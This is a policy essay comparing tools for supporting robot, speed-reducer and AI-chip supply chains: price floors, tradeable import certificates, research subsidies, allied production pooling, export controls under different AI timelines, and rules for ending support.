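A purchasing standard is hard to write for humanoid robots because, unlike gearboxes and magnets, they change too quickly for a five-year order. A government that ordered thousands of today's model for delivery in 2031 would probably receive obsolete robots. Smaller annual orders, each with a new specification, would still help factories like RoboFab, which need customers more than space.

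A price floor protects a producer if the market price collapses. For each unit sold, the government pays

payment = max(0, F − P)

where F is the guaranteed price and P is the market price. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials $110 per kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth ingredient of strong magnets. That was nearly twice the Chinese price at the time. The department also promised that buyers would take all the magnets from the company's next factory for ten years, and it will receive 30% of any gain above $110 once that factory is running.

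A price floor suits magnets because a dominant rival could otherwise cut its prices until the new plant went bankrupt. The producer still has a reason to lower its costs because it keeps the savings. However, the rival can make the floor more expensive for the government by cutting prices. With a floor of $110 per kilogram, a fall in the market price from $60 to $40 would raise the government's payment from $50 to $70 per kilogram, so the government should limit the quantity it covers.

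Motor makers would pay for a minimum price on imports. Foreign sellers that stayed in the market would also earn more per unit, as Japanese memory makers did after 1986.

### Tradeable import certificates

Import certificates limit imports according to how much a country exports. The investor Warren Buffett proposed them in 2003 to reduce the US trade deficit. *Tradeable Import Certificates* (Kranz, 2025) adapts them to a single strategic sector. Companies earn certificates by exporting and sell them to importers, who need one for each unit they bring in. The price of a certificate works like a tariff on imports and a subsidy for exports.

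Suppose a country uses 100 machines of many kinds and wants to make 80, more than it would under free trade. In Kranz's model of two equal-sized markets, the cheapest way is to specialise: the country makes 40 machines for itself and 40 for export, and imports the other 60. Each exported machine must then earn 60/40 = 1.5 certificates. In general,

certificates per export = (2 − X) / X

where X is the production target as a share of what the country uses, here 0.8. Exporters keep the value of one certificate per machine and the state takes the rest, so that the tariff and the export subsidy are equal.

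The scheme is a good defence against hidden subsidies. If the rival secretly subsidises its machines, importers want more certificates, and the higher certificate price increases both the protection and the reward for exporting. Even if the country imported all 100 machines it used, at 1.5 certificates per export it would have to export about 67, so its output cannot fall below that, whatever the rival spends. With 1.25 certificates per export, the guaranteed minimum would be the full 80. Kranz calculates that hidden subsidies would be worthwhile only if the rival valued extra production about seven times as much as it would need to under an agreement with fixed tariffs. The protection also disappears automatically once the trade deficit is small enough.

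Certificates work badly in a concentrated industry, because large producers can export less to make certificates scarce and keep out foreign competitors. If each export earns one certificate, two large domestic firms would export 50% less than competitive firms would, and eight would export 12.5% less. Kranz considers the scheme unpromising for small sectors such as some rare earths, and speed reducers have the same problem. The scheme also assumes that factories could switch to other products in the sector during a crisis. For example, a lathe factory might be able to switch to milling machines but not to magnets.

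For US robots, 1.5 certificates per dollar exported would be far too strict at first. The United States exported $169 million of industrial robots in 2024, so that ratio would permit only about $250 million of imports, compared with the $707 million it bought. It could start at 4.2 certificates per dollar, which would allow about the current level of imports, and lower the number as plants opened. Factories would still pay more for robots whenever the certificates had a price.

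### Products that gain value as more people use them

A robot that many factories use attracts more software and repair technicians. Each buyer ignores this benefit to others, so factories buy too few robots. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) models two governments that subsidise their own firms' research, and the importing country can also tax the foreign firm's sales.

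If the two firms' products do not compete, the importing country should pay this share of its own firm's research costs:

s = 1 / (1 + 2(1 − b))

Here b measures how much the product gains from wider use. The share is a third when b is 0 and a half when b is 0.5. It is above zero even when b is 0 because a firm without close competitors produces too little.

When the products do compete, a subsidy in one country gives the other a reason to raise its own. If the products are close substitutes, much of the subsidies' effect is business stealing, and the exporting country loses. If the benefits of wider use are also weak, the two countries lose overall. If those benefits are strong and the products are complements or very different, both countries can gain without any agreement. For products that compete a little, both gain only if the importing country subsidises imports instead of taxing them.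 Hashimzade and Sun also find larger gains from research that improves the product than from research that lowers production costs. Their numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real industry.

American and Chinese humanoids that do the same factory jobs are close substitutes, so rival subsidies for them would mostly move sales from one country to the other. American software that runs on Japanese robot arms complements them, so supporting it could help both countries. A government could therefore limit its support to things that many makers can use, such as common software interfaces, and leave imports open. But the model omits security, and a hostile government that controls a robot's updates can do more damage if the robot is widely used.

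### Pooling production with allies

Rush Doshi, a former China official on the US National Security Council, argues that the United States is too small to match China alone. China's manufacturing capacity is twice that of the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Balancing a bigger China*. Doshi proposes "allied scale", in which the United States and its allies combine their markets and factories. An op-ed in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) puts such a coalition's share of world manufacturing at half, compared with a third for China.

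Doshi applied this to robots in March 2026, in testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (*Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* (2026)). The allies would form a common market for robots that treats members better than it treats China. The United States would gradually encourage companies to use American and allied suppliers, especially Japanese ones, and support the industry with research money and public purchasing.

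Learning by doing makes pooling production across countries attractive. Suppose, using invented figures, that five countries each want 10,000 robots and that the cost per robot falls 20% each time a plant's cumulative output doubles. If one plant makes all 50,000, its last robot costs about 40% less than the last robot from a plant that makes only 10,000, assuming separate plants learn nothing from one another.

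Doshi concedes that the coalition's advantage is "entirely theoretical", according to *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. The coalition's manufacturing total also includes food and furniture, and having half of the world's factories does not help if none of them can process enough dysprosium.

A shared plant can be in only one country, so the other four have to pay for jobs abroad or compete to attract it with subsidies. Security gains can also be uneven. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits a trade deal with Taiwan for raising TSMC's planned US investment to $265 billion. This makes American chip supply safer, but many Taiwanese worry that their island will lose some of its protection if other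 countries depend on it less.

Allies also have reason to doubt the United States. New duties on Canadian goods took effect on 30 October 2026, according to Newsroom America, two days after the president ordered talks on robots. The US rule on mobile robots still counts parts from Japan and Germany as foreign. A Japanese gearbox maker would take a large risk by building a plant mainly for American customers.

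Doshi recommends starting with small projects and putting commitments into law, because a new president can easily reverse an executive order. Doshi also argues that alliances have survived serious shocks before and that the alternatives are worse. The claim about alternatives is more convincing for Washington than for its allies, which can also sell to both sides. Allies would have more reason to join if the United States counted their parts as domestic and promised to buy them. ITIF's *Slowing China's advance* (2026) urges allies to adopt the same measures as the United States, but if they got nothing in return, they would mainly be giving up Chinese customers.

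### How AI timelines change the choice

If AI decides the balance of power within a few years, as some people expect, a factory that opens in 2032 may be too late to matter, while an export control starts to work almost at once. In the earlier example, the control left the rival with 88 units instead of 135 in year three, but with 362 instead of 172 in year seven. The control could therefore succeed if the decisive period came in year three and fail if it came in year seven.

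Supporters of delaying the rival assume that:

- powerful AI will arrive soon and depend on large numbers of chips,
- a lead of a year or less will bring a lasting advantage, and
- the rival will not catch up by other means or do serious damage in retaliation.

People who favor building up production assume that AI will take decades to change the economy, or that its effects will depend on how many factories, robots and power stations a country has. They also expect the rival to replace what it can no longer buy. Some doubt that a lead in AI models would last even if it came early.

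A government can choose its measures without knowing who is right about when the decisive period will come. Suppose, using invented figures, that an export control gains $10 billion if the period comes within four years and loses $6 billion if it comes later. A factory programme costs $3 billion, and returns nothing if the period comes early and $8 billion if it comes later. If p is the chance that the period comes early, the control is worthwhile when 10p > 6(1 − p), or p is above 37.5%. The factories are worthwhile when 8(1 − p) > 3, or p is below 62.5%. Between those values the government should do both, and it should reject one only if it is quite confident about the timing.

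If AI will soon be able to run factories with little human help, a country should buy robots now from the cheapest source that is safe enough, and an import ban would be a mistake. It should also prefer fast projects, such as converting old car plants, to opening new mines. If that capability is many years away, the country can wait for domestic suppliers, but the losses from a protected industry that stops improving would also last longer.

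### Speed reducers, humanoids and AI accelerators

The times below come from the earlier estimates and are rough:

| | Speed reducers | Humanoid robots | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main US goal | Secure supply at a low price | Safe robots and a domestic industry | Keep the lead over China and reduce dependence on Taiwan |
| Who leads | Japan, with China gaining | China, with about 90% of output in 2025 | US designers and Taiwanese factories |
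| Time to an alternative | 2 to 3 years for a new plant | 3½ to 8½ years for competitive joints without Chinese parts | For China, probably until about 2030. For the United States, several years to make and package most of its own |
| Who pays | Taxpayers for a subsidy, robot makers for a tariff | Taxpayers for public orders, factories for a ban | Taxpayers for plants, data centres for a tariff, chip companies for lost exports |
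| Case for industrial policy | Small makers struggle to borrow, and every robot maker benefits from more capacity | Makers lack customers and still have much to learn | Plants in Arizona are insurance against a war over Taiwan |
| Case for import restriction | Protects new plants if China sells below cost | Keeps out robots whose software a rival controls | Pushes chipmakers to build in the United States |
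| Case for export control | Withholding grinding machines could slow China's growth | Withholding computer modules could delay Chinese makers | Chips are scarce and China cannot yet match them |

For speed reducers, the best choice is probably loans and purchase commitments, shared with Japan. A tariff on them would hurt robot makers, and China already makes too many of them for an export control to achieve much.

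Humanoid robots are the hardest case. For them, public orders are better than subsidies for every new company, and a ban makes sense only for manufacturers controlled by a rival country.

The case for export controls is stronger for AI accelerators than for the other two products, especially if timelines are short. Doshi's testimony cites company roadmaps that imply Nvidia's best chip will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in two years. Import tariffs have the weakest case, since they make it more expensive for the United States to use the lead it already has. The exemption for data centres avoids most of this cost, but a review that could remove it was due on 1 July and was still unpublished in late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

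### When to stop

Support should end when an industry succeeds or when it clearly won't. Companies will usually argue for an extension in either case, so the measure should expire unless the government decides to renew it.

Recent US tariffs on metals and machinery have no end date, although the June 2026 tariff cuts for machinery expire automatically. The White House told officials to inform the president if any of the measures are no longer necessary, but it set no deadline for this and no test for deciding what is necessary.

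An expiry date must leave enough time to build a plant, so the government could set a deadline for opening it and then pay for a fixed number of years.

#### Cost and export targets

In an invented example, a plant whose gearboxes initially cost $1,400 each to make, when imports cost $1,000, could receive a subsidy of $400 per unit for two years, $250 for the next two and $100 for the last two. These payments should stay fixed whatever the plant's actual costs are, so that the company keeps the difference if it improves faster than the schedule and loses money if it falls behind. If the government covered actual costs instead, the company would have no reason to reduce them. The $1,000 import price should come from allied products of similar quality, because a rival may be selling at a loss.

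Export targets, which some East Asian governments used, are harder to check. A company can meet one by selling abroad at a loss and recovering the loss at home, so auditors need to check prices as well as quantities. Exports are also a poor test for a plant that exists for emergencies. A better test is to stop its deliveries from abroad for a month and see whether it can keep producing.

#### Independent audits

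The auditors should not work for the company or for the department that runs the programme, since both would look bad if it failed. They need access to the company's accounts, and they should publish their findings before any decision to extend the support.

Suppose the government supports ten firms with $20 million each per year for five years, and only three will succeed (invented figures). Funding all of them to the end costs $1 billion. If an audit after two years correctly identifies the seven failures and their funding ends, the total falls to $580 million. But audits can be wrong. Stopping one of the three good firms would save another $60 million but might lose the most valuable company in the programme. A firm that misses one target should perhaps get smaller payments, and lose them completely only if it misses the next.

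#### Signs of failure

Some signs should lead to an early review of a subsidy or import restriction:

- Output doubles, but the cost gap with imports hardly changes. The gap then probably has little to do with experience.
- Companies ask for protection against imported parts as well as finished robots.
- Profits rise while investment and research do not.
- Many small firms enter and few leave, as happened in Chinese shipbuilding.
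- Buyers delay automation or move production abroad because equipment costs too much.

Officials should estimate each year how much of the controlled product the rival would have had without the export control. The control is failing if the rival's own production is on course to pass that level before the lead has brought any benefit, or if companies in other countries have taken over the sales. Lifting the control at that point may not bring the customers back, so officials should review export controls early, while the rival would still prefer to buy.
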